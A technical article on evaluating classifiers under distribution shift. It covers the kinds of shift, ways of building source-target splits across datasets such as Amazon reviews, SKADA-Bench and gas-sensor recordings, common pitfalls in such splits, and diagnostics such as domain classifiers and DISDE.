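# Evaluating Classifiers under Distribution Shift: Source-Target Pairs, Averages and Results per Shift

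## Source, target and the kinds of shift between them

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes using a rule fitted to labelled examples. Its developers usually hold back some of the examples, run the classifier on them and report the share it labels correctly. That share reasonably predicts later performance only while later inputs resemble the examples. Often they do not, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner, a camera has to work at night or a shop starts selling different products. Researchers call this difference distribution shift and study it by training a classifier on data from one setting and testing it on data from another.

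Product reviews are a long-standing test case. Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007), in *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*, tested classifiers that mark reviews as positive or negative across kinds of product, because people express approval differently about different things and nobody can label reviews of everything in advance. *Feature-Level Domain Adaptation* (2015) reports results on Amazon reviews for logistic regression, a simple linear method, applied to the words in each review. A classifier trained on book reviews labelled 81.2% of reviews of kitchen goods correctly, compared with 90.5% for one trained on kitchen reviews. The opposite direction was harder, with the kitchen-trained classifier labelling 72.3% of book reviews correctly, compared with 85.5% for the one trained on books. Stronger text models have since raised such figures. *A Two-Stage Framework with Self-Supervised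 Distillation For Cross-Domain Text Classification* (2023) reports about 92% for BERT, a pretrained language model, fine-tuned on book reviews and tested on kitchen reviews.

A domain is a set of examples gathered under one condition, such as one product category, one hospital or one recording session. The source domain supplies the training data, and the target domain supplies the test data. A shift is an ordered pair of source and target, such as books → kitchen. Kitchen → books is a different shift with its own score, so the four Amazon categories (books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances) make twelve shifts. Theorists define a domain more abstractly. *Moment-Based Domain Adaptation* (2020) defines it as a probability density over inputs together with a labelling function, which assigns each input a value between 0 and 1. Under this definition, two domains can differ in the distribution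 of their inputs, in how those inputs are labelled, or in both.

### How the distribution can change

Write X for the input and Y for its label. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of each combination, and there are two ways to factor it:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

The first factoring, P(X)P(Y|X), multiplies how often an input occurs by how likely each label is given that input. The second, P(Y)P(X|Y), multiplies how common a class is by how likely each input is within that class. In *SKADA-Bench*, a benchmark of methods for coping with shift, Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) write out both factorings for source and target and name the kinds of shift by what changes.

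Under covariate shift, the distribution of the input variables (covariates), P(X), changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. Brightness and contrast change, but what counts as a pedestrian does not. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) distinguishes "pure" covariate shift, in which the class proportions P(Y) stay the same, from "mixed" covariate shift, in which they also change. The day-to-night shift is mixed if fewer people walk at night.

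Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a pandemic, in which a disease becomes more common but its symptoms don't change. The right diagnosis for a given symptom can still change. Suppose 80% of people with the disease have a fever, and 10% of people without it do. When 1% of the population is ill, Bayes' rule gives a feverish patient a 7% chance of having the disease. When 20% is ill, the chance is 67%. P(Y|X) changes substantially, but this is still label shift because P(X|Y) is the same in both cases.

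Knowing how the source examples were selected helps identify the kind of shift. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) describes covariate shift as the result of sampling by features and label shift as the result of sampling by label. Keeping only long reviews is sampling by a feature, while keeping equal numbers of positive and negative reviews is sampling by label. The labelled Amazon data is often balanced in this second way. For example, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Domain-Sensitive and Sentiment-Aware Word Embeddings*, used 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews from each category. P(Y) is therefore the same for books and kitchen goods in their data, even if it differs on the website.

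Conditional shift is a change in P(Y|X). In the medical survey's example from the same pandemic, radiologists after 2020 might label certain hazy patterns in a chest X-ray as COVID-19 pneumonia where they had once labelled them as bacterial pneumonia. The Amazon reviews contain a milder version. Shi and colleagues found that "lightweight" is a complaint about a book but praise for a vacuum cleaner, and that "mysterious" is praise for a novel but usually means that an electronic device has broken down for no clear reason. Their model estimates the probability that a word has the same meaning and sentiment in two categories. The estimate for "lightweight" is 0.999 between books and DVDs and 0.241 between books and kitchen appliances.

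Whether "lightweight" is a case of conditional shift depends on what the classifier receives as input. If it receives only that word, the correct label changes with the category. If it receives the whole review, the text will usually show that the product is a vacuum cleaner, so a single labelling rule could cover both categories, and the shift is then covariate shift. The kind of shift therefore depends partly on how the experimenter represents the data, and two people can classify the same pair of domains differently without either being wrong.

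Papers use different terms for these shifts. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large pretrained models, treats conditional shift, concept shift and concept drift as the same thing. In *Distribution-Based Categorization of Classifier Transfer Learning*, Sousa, Alexandre and colleagues (2017) use "response shift" for a change in P(Y|X) alone and "complete shift" for a change in both P(Y|X) and P(X). Lalou and colleagues count a change in either P(Y|X) or P(X|Y) as conditional shift. Taken literally, their definition also includes covariate shift, because changing P(X) while P(Y|X) stays fixed generally changes P(X|Y) too. Anyone comparing papers therefore has to check which distribution each term refers to. Here, conditional shift always means a change in P(Y|X).

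Theory gives a reason for keeping changes in inputs apart from changes in labelling. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, restate an earlier bound for two-class problems, due to Zhao and colleagues (2019), which in words is:

target error ≤ source error + distance between the two P(X) + disagreement between the two labelling functions

The disagreement is the smaller of two averages, one over source inputs and one over target inputs. Chen and Xia object that this last term has no definite value when some inputs occur in only one domain. For example, if no book review contains the phrase "dishwasher-safe", any label for a book review containing it would fit the book data equally well. They propose matching source inputs with target inputs at the lowest total distance, a technique known as optimal transport, and comparing labels across the matched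 pairs. They add a small penalty term to make the matching unique. The result can be estimated from samples, but it depends on how the analyst chooses to measure distance between inputs.

### Why an unchanged labelling rule does not protect accuracy

Under covariate shift, the correct answer for every input stays the same, but accuracy can still fall a lot simply because the classifier receives more of the inputs it handles badly.

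Suppose a classifier labels 95% of easy inputs correctly and 70% of hard ones. In the source, 90% of inputs are easy, so its accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%. In the target, only 20% are easy, so its accuracy is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70% = 75%. Accuracy falls by 17.5 points even though it is unchanged within each group. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists this pattern as sub-population shift. Both domains are mixtures of the same component distributions, but the weights on the components change. A reader who sees only the two totals will probably conclude that the classifier generalises poorly, whereas one who also sees the accuracy for each group would naturally conclude that the target is harder.

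Some inputs are hard for every possible classifier, as an example from Sousa and colleagues shows. The input takes one of five values, −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, and the probability of a positive label is 1/9, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 8/9 respectively. The best classifier answers "negative" below zero and "positive" from zero up, but it still errs one time in nine at −2 and 2, one time in four at −1 and 1, and half the time at 0. In the source, the five values have probabilities 0.225, 0.2, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.225, and the error is 22.5%. In the target, the probabilities are 0.3, 0.19, 0.02, 0.19 and 0.3, and the error is 17.2%. The labelling rule and the best classifier are the same in both, but accuracy is about five points higher in the target because few of its inputs are at 0, where the label is most uncertain. If source and target were exchanged, accuracy would fall by the same amount.

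Accuracy can also fall because the classifier was fitted to the source. Training favors a rule with a low average error on the source, and errors in a region with few source examples barely affect that average, so training can select a rule that is badly wrong there. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a face detector that did well on every benchmark but failed on close-ups in which the face filled the whole image. The training set had contained no such pictures. Close-ups of faces are not ambiguous, so a detector trained on them would presumably have worked. Importance weighting, which makes target-like source examples count for more in training, is a remedy for this kind of misfit, but it does not help with inputs that are ambiguous to every classifier.

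The review data allows a rough diagnosis of the loss on books → kitchen. Logistic regression scores 90.5% when trained and tested on kitchen reviews, higher than when trained and tested on book reviews, so kitchen reviews are if anything easier to classify. Harder inputs can hardly explain the loss, so it has to come from a rule fitted to the wrong part of the input space, from words that change their meaning, or from both.

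A shift does not always lower the score. In the 2015 experiments, the electronics-trained classifier got 89.0% of kitchen reviews right, slightly more than the 88.4% for one trained and tested on electronics. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compares validation and test accuracy on eight tasks from the SALT collection, all with marked shifts in the inputs. Accuracy rose on six of them, in one case by 63.4 points. The paper's explanation is that the test data can favor the majority classes, and such a gain is not evidence of a better classifier.

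### What the method may see

A comparison between two methods under the same shift is fair only if both have access to the same information. In the source-only setting, the developer has only labelled source examples and doesn't see the target until the test. In unsupervised domain adaptation, the developer also has target inputs without their labels, such as kitchen reviews without their star ratings. In domain generalization, the developer has labelled examples from several sources but no access to the target, so the method has to rely on patterns that hold across the sources, which may not hold in the target.

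Chen and Xia distinguish adaptation from generalization by access to target data, regardless of the number of sources. The 2023 study of Amazon reviews included twelve tasks with a single source and four with several, and classified all sixteen as domain adaptation.

Unlabelled target inputs are useful, but on their own they give information only about P(X), not P(Y|X). The textbook chapter gives an extreme example in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped while the pictures stay the same. The unlabelled target data would be indistinguishable from the source data, but every answer would be wrong. No method can guard against such a change without target labels, so every adaptation method relies on an assumption about what has stayed fixed. Lalou and colleagues note that the kind of shift is often unknown in real applications, so the developer often cannot tell whether the assumption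 holds.

In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) asked under what conditions a classifier trained on a source can be expected to do well on a target. Their question starts from the two distributions, whereas someone who runs a benchmark starts with a table of scores and only partial knowledge of the distributions behind them. That person has to work out what scores on any number of shifts can show about a classifier's robustness, especially on a shift that nobody has tested.

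## Splitting a real dataset into source and target

Experimenters usually have to make the source and target themselves, because most public datasets contain only labelled examples and some extra information about each one, such as the product that a review describes, the person who wore a sensor or the day of a recording. They group the examples by one piece of that information. Their decisions at this stage can change the final average by more than the difference between two competing methods.

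### The recipe

The experimenter should first choose the attribute that groups the examples, based on what will change when the classifier goes into use. A shop about to sell new kinds of product needs a split by product category, and a hospital that will apply a model to next year's patients needs a split by date. A random split suits neither, because it puts every product category and every year in both the source and the target.

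The experimenter then chooses which groups act as source and which as target. With k domains, training on each one and testing on each of the others gives k × (k − 1) ordered shifts. Two domains give two shifts, and fifty hospitals would give 2,450. Some of these shifts may make no sense. If the domains are periods of time, for instance, a classifier in use would not be trained on later data and applied to earlier data. An experimenter who cannot run every pair should choose the subset before seeing any scores. Another option is to pool all domains except the target into a single source, as the benchmark DomainBed does, which gives one shift per target.

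The experimenter also has to choose the size and class proportions of each domain. If one domain has 10,000 examples and another has 2,000, the two directions differ in the amount of training data as well as in the shift. Taking 2,000 from each removes that difference but leaves 8,000 examples unused. Giving every domain the same class proportions keeps label shift out of the experiment, which makes the scores easier to interpret. But the real target may well have different proportions, and scores from an equalised benchmark don't measure how well the classifier handles that change.

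Finally, the experimenter sets test data apart. In SKADA-Bench, Lalou and colleagues randomly divide both source and target into 80% for training and 20% for testing, with the same class proportions in each part. They make five such splits for all methods except the deep-learning ones. They give adaptation methods only the training parts and use the two test parts only to measure final accuracy. The source needs a test part too, because accuracy on examples the classifier has trained on would exaggerate the drop from source to target.

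Some studies don't divide the target. *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (Sun, Feng and Saenko, 2015) introduced CORAL, which transforms the source features so that their variances and correlations match those of the target. Its object recognition experiments followed the usual protocol of the time and tested on all the target images, so CORAL had already used every test image, though not its label, during adaptation. This setup is reasonably realistic for someone with one fixed batch of pictures to label, but less so for a system that receives new pictures every day, because those would not have been available during adaptation.

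### Product category

The Amazon reviews of Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira are the simplest case. They cover four product categories, each with 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews. Using one category as the source and another as the target gives 4 × 3 = 12 shifts. All twelve have the same amount of source data available and the same class proportions in source and target, so neither can explain why one shift is harder than another.

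Not every dataset called "Amazon reviews" has this design. SKADA-Bench has the same four categories and twelve shifts, but its reviews come from a later collection and the task is to predict one of four rating classes. Lalou and colleagues note that the class proportions differ between categories. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time with four equally common classes and 50% with two, so accuracies from the two versions are not comparable.

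Some experimenters run only some of the twelve shifts. For their review experiments, Sun and colleagues followed a 2013 protocol by Gong, Grauman and Sha that has four: kitchen → DVDs, DVDs → books, books → electronics and electronics → kitchen. Each category is the source once and the target once. However, the protocol omits the reverse of these four shifts, and it leaves out both directions between books and kitchen appliances and between DVDs and electronics.

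Shifts between similar categories also make up a larger share of the cycle (two of four) than of the full set (four of twelve). Books resemble DVDs, since reviewers of both write about plots and characters, and electronics resemble kitchen appliances. Without adaptation, the two shifts between similar categories in the cycle average about 79.9% in the results of Sun and colleagues, compared with about 73.5% for the other two. If the eight missing shifts had the same averages for similar and dissimilar categories, the average over all twelve would be about 75.6%, roughly a point below the published 76.7%. This estimate is rough because some categories are harder to classify than others whatever the source.

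An offset like this matters little when two methods run on the same four shifts. But with so few shifts, the ranking of the methods can depend on a single shift. The table gives the accuracies, in percent, that Sun and colleagues report for four of the methods they compared. The last column leaves out kitchen → DVDs. Subspace alignment matches the main directions of variation in the source to those in the target, and kernel mean matching gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target.

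| Method | Kitchen → DVDs | DVDs → books | Books → electronics | Electronics → kitchen | Mean of four | Mean without kitchen → DVDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 72.2 | 76.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 76.7 | 78.1 |
| Subspace alignment | 78.4 | 74.7 | 75.6 | 79.3 | 77.0 | 76.5 |
| Kernel mean matching | 72.2 | 78.6 | 76.9 | 83.5 | 77.8 | 79.7 |
| CORAL | 73.9 | 78.3 | 76.3 | 83.6 | 78.0 | 79.4 |

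CORAL has the best mean over the four shifts, but it falls behind kernel mean matching when kitchen → DVDs is left out. Leaving out that shift affects subspace alignment even more. Its mean is slightly better than no adaptation over all four shifts but 1.6 points worse over three, because a gain of 6.2 points on kitchen → DVDs outweighs losses on two of the others. A lead of 0.2 points over four shifts is weak evidence about the other eight, although Sun and colleagues used an existing protocol and nothing suggests that anyone chose the four shifts to favour a method.

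Incomplete sets can also distort the level of an average far more than they do in the reviews. Office31 contains pictures of 31 kinds of office object from three domains, Amazon, a webcam and a DSLR camera, which make six shifts. Several of the deep-learning methods in the comparison by Sun and colleagues have scores for only three of these: Amazon → webcam, DSLR → webcam and webcam → DSLR. One of the classifiers without adaptation in that comparison averages 64.4% over all six shifts and 80.4% over those three. It scores 93.1% and 97.4% on the shifts between the two cameras but no more than 55.7% on any other. Comparing a three-shift average from one paper with a six-shift average from another could therefore show a gain of 16 points for the same classifier.

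### Session, person and device

Sensor measurements vary with the occasion, the wearer and the instrument, and a dataset can be split by any of these. SKADA-Bench includes electrical brain signals from nine people who imagined moving their right hand, left hand, feet or tongue. The classifier predicts which movement the person imagined. For each person, Lalou and colleagues use the first recording session as the source and the second as the target, which gives nine shifts. They do not test the reverse direction.

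These nine shifts test whether a classifier calibrated for one person still works for that person in a later session. Splitting by person would test whether it works for someone new, a different and probably harder practical problem. With nine people, that split would give 9 × 8 = 72 ordered shifts. The same recordings can therefore support two benchmarks with very different scores, and readers can easily miss which one was used if a paper mentions "cross-session" or "cross-subject" only in passing.

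Activity recognition software uses signals from the motion sensors in phones and watches to tell, for instance, walking from climbing stairs. Balditsyn, Lalanda and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Machine Learning-Based Pervasive Systems*, explain that such software often fails on new data because people of different age, gender and fitness perform the same activity differently, and because devices differ in their sensors, operating systems and hardware generations. The public dataset HHAR (Heterogeneity Human Activity Recognition) contains recordings from several people and several models of phone and watch, so an experimenter can similarly choose to hold out either a person or a device model.

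A source and target split by one attribute may also differ in another. Suppose an experimenter trains on one phone model and tests on another. If different people carried the two models, the score reflects the change of person as well as the change of phone. Using the same people in source and target removes that problem, but if someone carried both phones on the same walk, both recordings capture the same steps, and the classifier is tested on movements it has in effect already trained on. The experimenter should therefore keep the people the same but put different walks in source and target.

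A broader option is to treat whole datasets as domains. Balditsyn and colleagues reproduce a grid from an earlier study, with training datasets as rows and test datasets as columns. The model was trained on 70% of the row's dataset and tested on 30% of the column's. Each cell gives the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Scores were high when the training and test data came from the same dataset and much lower when they did not. Such a grid shows realistically how software performs when it moves to a new population with new equipment. It doesn't help much in finding the cause of a drop, because people, devices and recording procedures all change together.

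#### Gas sensors and time

Gas sensor data is well suited to splits by time. The electrical resistance of a metal oxide sensor changes in the presence of gases, and an array of these sensors can identify a gas from the pattern of responses. The responses drift over months as the sensors age and residues of earlier gases build up on them. Saarland University's *Lab Calibrations of MOS Gas Sensors* contains two laboratory calibrations of the same type of sensor, made a year apart, so the first can serve as the source and the second as the target.

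A split by time works only if the experimenters did not record different classes at different times. *Drift in a popular metal oxide sensor dataset reveals limitations* (Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues, 2022) shows that a well-known dataset, published by Vergara and colleagues in 2013, does not meet this condition. The dataset holds 18,000 measurements of ten gases, made over 16 months with 72 sensors in a wind tunnel. The original description mentions a random order, which readers could assume applies to the gases too. Dennler and colleagues took the recording times from the file names and found that the gas never alternated from one trial to the next. Each gas was measured in its own blocks, sometimes weeks or months away from those of other gases.

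Since the sensors drifted over the same months, a classifier could identify the gas by recognising when the measurement took place. To test this, Dennler and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the first tenth of a second of each trial, when there was no gas to detect because it entered the tunnel only after 20 seconds. The classifier picked the right gas out of ten 94.3% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing.

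The standard remedy is to subtract each sensor's starting level from the rest of its recording. This necessarily brought accuracy down to chance at the start of the trial. But five seconds in, still well before any gas was released, accuracy was clearly above chance again. The sensors also drifted within each trial, in a way that depended on the period too, so the corrected data still contained information about the recording date.

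Dennler and colleagues then looked for a subset of the data that would still allow a fair test. They kept three gases measured close together in time, left out the sensor that drifted most and used data from a less affected position in the tunnel. Without the subtraction, accuracy was about 75% before the gas arrived and barely changed afterwards. With it, accuracy stayed just above the chance level of 33.3% until the gas was released, then rose to slightly more than 60%. A sound experiment should show this rise from near chance, but the final accuracy is far below the near-perfect results on the full dataset. Part of the difference may come from the new position, where the sensors probably received less gas.

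Eighteen publications had used the full dataset for gas classification without precautions against this problem, and at least one reported 100% accuracy. Dennler and colleagues conclude that many of these studies, and possibly all, overestimated their methods. They add that low scores on better datasets may have looked like failures by comparison. *A Study of Drift Effect in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor* (Chang, Byun and colleagues, 2023) describes the cause as an incorrect experimental design. The finding applies to the wind-tunnel recordings, not to a separate dataset that Vergara and colleagues published in 2012 for research on drift compensation.

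Dennler and colleagues recommend measuring the gases in a shuffled order and returning to a reference gas at short intervals, so that anyone can measure the drift. Where shuffling is impractical, they suggest recording every gas in several batches at different times and taking training and test data from separate batches. Either method allows a sound source-target split by time, with all the classes on both sides. Dennler and colleagues also praise Vergara and colleagues for publishing raw recordings with exact times, since nobody could have found the problem without this data.

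A newer dataset makes such checks easier. Wörner, Eimler and Pein-Hackelbusch (2025), in *Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays*, published a year of measurements from a commercial electronic nose because few drift datasets existed and some were outdated or lacked experimental detail. Each of the 700 measurements begins with five minutes of clean air. Before using the dataset as a benchmark, an experimenter can train a classifier to identify the substance from those five minutes alone. If the classifier does better than chance, the recordings contain information about the substance that doesn't come from its smell.

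### The value of one feature

Tables of patients or loans often have no obvious sessions or product categories to split on, but any column can be used instead. Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026) do this in *Entropic Projection Alignment* with three public tables: Adult (48,842 people, with income as the label), HELOC (9,871 cases of home-equity credit, with default as the label) and NHANES I (8,593 people from a health survey, with death as the label). If a column is numerical, they cut the table at its median and use each half in turn as the target. If it is categorical, they separate the rows of one category from the rest. Repeating this for every column and category of the three tables gives 292 shifts.

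Each cut divides the rows into two sets, A and B. The source is A plus a random 10% of B, and the target is the other 90% of B. Without that 10%, the source would contain no examples from the target's side of the cut.

Overlap matters because many corrections for covariate shift use importance weighting, that is, they reweight the source examples to resemble the target. Suppose the cut is at age 40, and every source example is below it while every target example is above it. Any weighted average of ages below 40 is itself below 40, so no choice of weights can reproduce the target's average age. The method of Amoukou and colleagues, which is itself a form of reweighting, looks for weights λ₁, …, λₙ that are positive, add up to 1 and satisfy

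λ₁Φ(x₁) + … + λₙΦ(xₙ) = average of Φ over the target

where Φ(x) is a list of features of example x. Of all the weights that satisfy this, it takes those closest to equal weighting. If the target average lies outside the range that the source can reach, the equation has no solution, and the method has to aim for the nearest reachable value instead. Labels pose the same difficulty as the phrase "dishwasher-safe" did for book reviews: with no source example above 40, any labelling rule for that age group fits the source equally well.

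Moving ten percent of the target's half into the source makes the problem solvable but not easy. Cutting HELOC at a median gives two halves of about 4,936 rows each. After the move, the source has about 5,429 rows, including about 494 from the target's half, or one in eleven. To imitate the target, the correction has to give those rows nearly all the weight, about eleven times their normal share, so the corrected result depends on about 494 examples instead of 5,429. In practice the number is even smaller, because Amoukou and colleagues train the classifier on one part of the source and keep another part for estimating the weights.

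Splits by category can leave much less overlap. If the target side is a category with 2% of the rows in Adult, the source has about 48,000 rows, and only about 98 of them come from that category. The 292 shifts all follow the same rule but differ greatly in usable overlap, so it would help if those who publish or use them reported the number of overlapping rows for each.

The overlap also limits how far the results generalize, because the classifier trains on at least a few examples like those in the target. Some real changes are more abrupt, such as a shop's first reviews of a product unlike anything it has sold before, and a method that does well on the 292 shifts could still fail there. An experimenter interested in abrupt change should leave out the 10% on purpose, though reweighting will then have few source examples like the target's to give more weight. Lalou and colleagues suspect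 that a lack of overlap helps explain why reweighting achieved little on the image datasets in SKADA-Bench.

With a feature split, the experimenter knows which column produced the shift. Amoukou and colleagues use this to test whether a method can identify that column, which would be hard to check with product categories or recording sessions. However, many of these splits do not increase the classifier's error. They group the 292 shifts by the difference between target and source error, where error is the average distance between the predicted probability and the true label. The groups range from about 15 points lower error in the target to about 21 points higher. Splitting on a feature also does not guarantee a pure covariate shift.

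Amoukou and colleagues also make a harsher version by changing the class proportions after the cut, discarding source examples until 20% of the source is positive and repeating target examples until 50% of the target is positive. For a more natural shift, they use US census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and treat each state in each year as a domain. The 50 states and Puerto Rico, over the five years from 2014 to 2018, make 255 domains and therefore 64,770 ordered source-target pairs. With this many pairs, the rule for choosing which ones to run is an essential part of the benchmark.

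### The 51 shifts of SKADA-Bench

SKADA-Bench combines all these kinds of splitting attribute. The table lists its eight real datasets with what Lalou and colleagues report about each.

| Dataset | Task | What separates source from target | Shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office31 | 31 kinds of office object | Device that captured the image | 6 |
| Office Home | 65 kinds of object | Image style: art, clip art, product picture or real-world photo | 12 |
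| MNIST/USPS | Ten handwritten digits | Collection, with clear or blurry images | 2 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Two topics of discussion | Not spelled out | 6 |
| Amazon Review | Four rating classes | Product category | 12 |
| Mushrooms | Poisonous or not | Stalk shape, enlarging or tapering | 2 |
| Phishing | Fraudulent or legitimate web page | Whether the IP address is available | 2 |
| Brain signals | Four imagined movements | Recording session of the same person | 9 |

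Most of the shift counts equal k × (k − 1), where k is the number of domains (two, three or four). The brain signals are an exception because each person contributes one forward shift. For 20 Newsgroups, a collection of about 20,000 documents under four broad headings, the paper gives two classes and six shifts but not the rule for the split. Four headings make six pairs, so each task is probably to tell two headings apart, with different subtopics in source and target.

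The 51 shifts are spread unevenly across datasets. Office Home and Amazon Review supply 24 of them, while Mushrooms and Phishing together supply four. By type of data, 20 shifts use images, 18 use text, nine use brain signals and four use tables. These counts reflect how many domains each dataset has rather than how often each kind of change occurs in practice, so the 51 "realistic shifts" are not a representative sample of the shifts a classifier might meet.

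The Mushrooms split resembles the feature cuts of Amoukou and colleagues but lacks their 10% overlap. Every mushroom in one domain has an enlarging stalk, and every mushroom in the other has a tapering one. A reweighting method can still match the two domains on other features, such as colour or smell, but not on stalk shape. Two benchmarks that both split on a feature can therefore pose quite different problems for a method.

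### How splits go wrong

#### Leaked duplicates

A duplicate that ends up on both sides of a split makes the shift look easier than it is. For example, a customer may post the same review for a book and its film version. Software for activity recognition usually cuts a recording into short windows, and if these overlap, neighbouring windows share part of their signal. Two cameras may have photographed the same stapler. Shared objects are worth checking for wherever two domains transfer as well as the webcam and DSLR pictures do, although similar lighting and backgrounds could also explain those high scores.

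Checking for identical rows catches only the simplest leaks. It is safer to assign whole units, such as all windows from one recording or all pictures of one object, to either the source or the target. Repeating examples to change the class proportions also creates duplicates, so the experimenter should set the test examples apart first. The 10% overlap in the feature splits doesn't cause a leak, because the rows that move into the source are removed from the target. It would cause one if the original table contained the same person twice.

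#### A class tied to a session

The gas recordings show that a classifier can score well on a random split by recognising the session. With a source-target split, relying on the session can lower the score instead. Suppose that, in the source, all measurements of ammonia come from January and all those of methane from March, and that the target contains both gases from a single week in June. A classifier that has learned to tell January from March will do badly in June. Its low score is partly due to the source, from which hardly any method could have learned to tell the gases apart, but it could be mistaken for poor robustness to sensor drift.

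Counting the examples by class and session before training will show whether the two are confounded. If a class occurs in only one session, no split of the existing data can separate them, and the experimenter has to drop the class or collect more recordings. If the classes are unevenly spread across sessions, the experimenter can test whether this matters by training a classifier on a part of the input that doesn't include the thing being classified, as Dennler and colleagues did with the seconds before the gas. The background of a picture or the margin of an X-ray could be used the same way.

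#### Sources of different sizes

Two shifts are hard to compare if one classifier had much more training data than the other. In SKADA-Bench, the sizes given for the Phishing data imply domains of about 3,800 and 7,300 pages, so one direction has almost twice as much source data as the other. In their object recognition data, Sun and colleagues trained on 20 pictures per class from three of the domains but only eight per class from the DSLR camera, because it had no more. With ten classes, the shifts from the DSLR domain had 80 training pictures and the others had 200.

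They also repeated the experiment with all the available source pictures, which shows how much the amount of data can matter. Without adaptation, accuracy on Amazon → DSLR rose from 33.1% to 44.6%, although the two domains were the same. Averaged over twelve shifts, subspace alignment's advantage over no adaptation fell from 8.1 points to 0.4 with the full source data, while CORAL's fell only from 8.9 points to 7.7.

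Sun and colleagues suggest that a classifier with more training data generalises better to other domains, which leaves less for adaptation to correct. This can be only part of the explanation, because more source data made the adapted classifier worse. The average rose by 3.3 points without adaptation but fell by 4.4 with subspace alignment. A claim that a method helps under a given shift is incomplete without the size of the source. The experimenter can use equally large samples from every domain, or run each shift at several source sizes if there is enough data.

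#### Shifts that share a domain

The twelve shifts between four product categories are not independent tests, because each category takes part in six of them, three times as source and three times as target. If the book reviews contain many wrong labels, half of the scores are affected. Of the 66 possible pairs of shifts, 54 have at least one category in common.

This affects claims of statistical significance. Lalou and colleagues compare each adaptation method with no adaptation using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the differences between paired scores lean to one side more than chance would explain. For each dataset, they include the scores from all shifts and all five random splits, which gives between 10 and 60 pairs. The test assumes that these pairs are independent, but the 60 pairs for the Amazon reviews all come from the same four categories, and the five random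 splits of each shift reuse most of the same reviews.

If n scores have equal variance and every pair has correlation ρ, their mean is as precise as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent scores. With a correlation of 0.3, twelve scores are equivalent to about 2.8 independent ones, and sixty to about 3.2. Running more random splits therefore adds almost no precision, and a test that treats all sixty scores as independent will find significant differences too easily. These figures are only an illustration, because the true correlations are unknown and certainly not all equal.

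The 292 feature splits have the same weakness, since they all come from three tables with 67,306 rows in total, and splitting on two closely related columns produces nearly the same source and target. The nine brain-signal shifts, however, come from nine different people and share no recordings, so their 45 pairs of scores may well contain more independent evidence than the 60 from the Amazon reviews.

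## Checking what changed between source and target

Splitting data by product category or by state doesn't show what kind of shift separates the source from the target. When a paper calls its pairs "covariate shift", the term may only describe the assumption behind the method it tests, and the pairs can still contain conditional shift, label shift or both. An experimenter can check whether P(X) differs using only unlabelled inputs. With target labels as well, the experimenter can estimate how much of the accuracy loss comes from the change in inputs and how much from the change in P(Y|X).

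### Training a classifier to recognise the domain

The experimenter pools the inputs from source and target and replaces their class labels with domain labels, 0 for source and 1 for target. The experimenter then trains an ordinary classifier to predict the domain on one part of the pool and tests it on the rest. If the pool contains equal numbers from both domains, guessing gives 50% accuracy, and clearly higher held-out accuracy shows that P(X) differs. With unequal numbers, AUROC is easier to interpret because chance is 0.5 whatever the proportions. AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random target input above a random source input.

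In the earlier example, 90% of source inputs are easy and 10% hard, while 20% of target inputs are easy and 80% hard. If a domain classifier is given only each input's difficulty, it does best by labeling easy inputs "source" and hard ones "target". It then classifies 90% of source inputs and 80% of target inputs correctly, which averages 85%.

A score near chance is weaker evidence than a high one, because the classifier may be too simple to find a difference between the distributions or may have too few examples. A high score does not show that the difference matters for the task. A logo in the corner of every target image but no source image would separate the domains perfectly and might not affect the task, so it helps to check which features the domain classifier relies on. As in any other split, all windows from one recording should go in the same part of the pooled data.

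The classifier's probabilities are useful too. Write p(x) and q(x) for how common an input x is in the source and in the target, π(x) for the predicted probability that x comes from the target, and α for the share of target inputs in the pool. By Bayes' rule,

q(x) / p(x) = π(x) / (1 − π(x)) × (1 − α) / α

This is the density ratio, which importance weighting uses to weight each source example. With equal numbers of source and target inputs, an easy input in the example has π = 0.2 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.18 and a ratio of 0.22. A hard input has π = 0.89 and a ratio of 8. If the pool instead held 10,000 source and 2,000 target inputs, the last factor would be 5, and an input with π = 0.5 would be five times as common in the target as in the source.

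Density ratios require accurate probabilities, not just accurate answers. Raising π from 0.99 to 0.999 doesn't change the answer, but it raises the ratio from 99 to 999, and a few inputs with ratios this large can dominate a weighted average.

### Dividing the accuracy drop

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, introduced a method called DISDE (Distribution Shift Decomposition) that divides the loss between the two causes. It needs enough labelled target examples to evaluate a classifier, but not enough to train one. To isolate the effect of P(Y|X), DISDE compares the classifier's accuracy under source labels and under target labels on the same distribution of inputs. Such a comparison makes sense only for inputs that occur in both domains, so the method defines a shared distribution:

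s(x) ∝ p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The sign ∝ means the values still have to be scaled to add up to 1. An input has a high probability under s if it is common in both domains and a low probability if it is rare in either.

No samples from s are available, but the domain classifier can be used to approximate them by reweighting the source and target examples. If the two pools are the same size, each source example gets the weight π(x) and each target example gets 1 − π(x), so the examples that are hardest to assign to the right domain count most. If the pools differ in size, both weights are divided by (1 − α)π(x) + α(1 − π(x)). Unlike density ratios, these weights are bounded.

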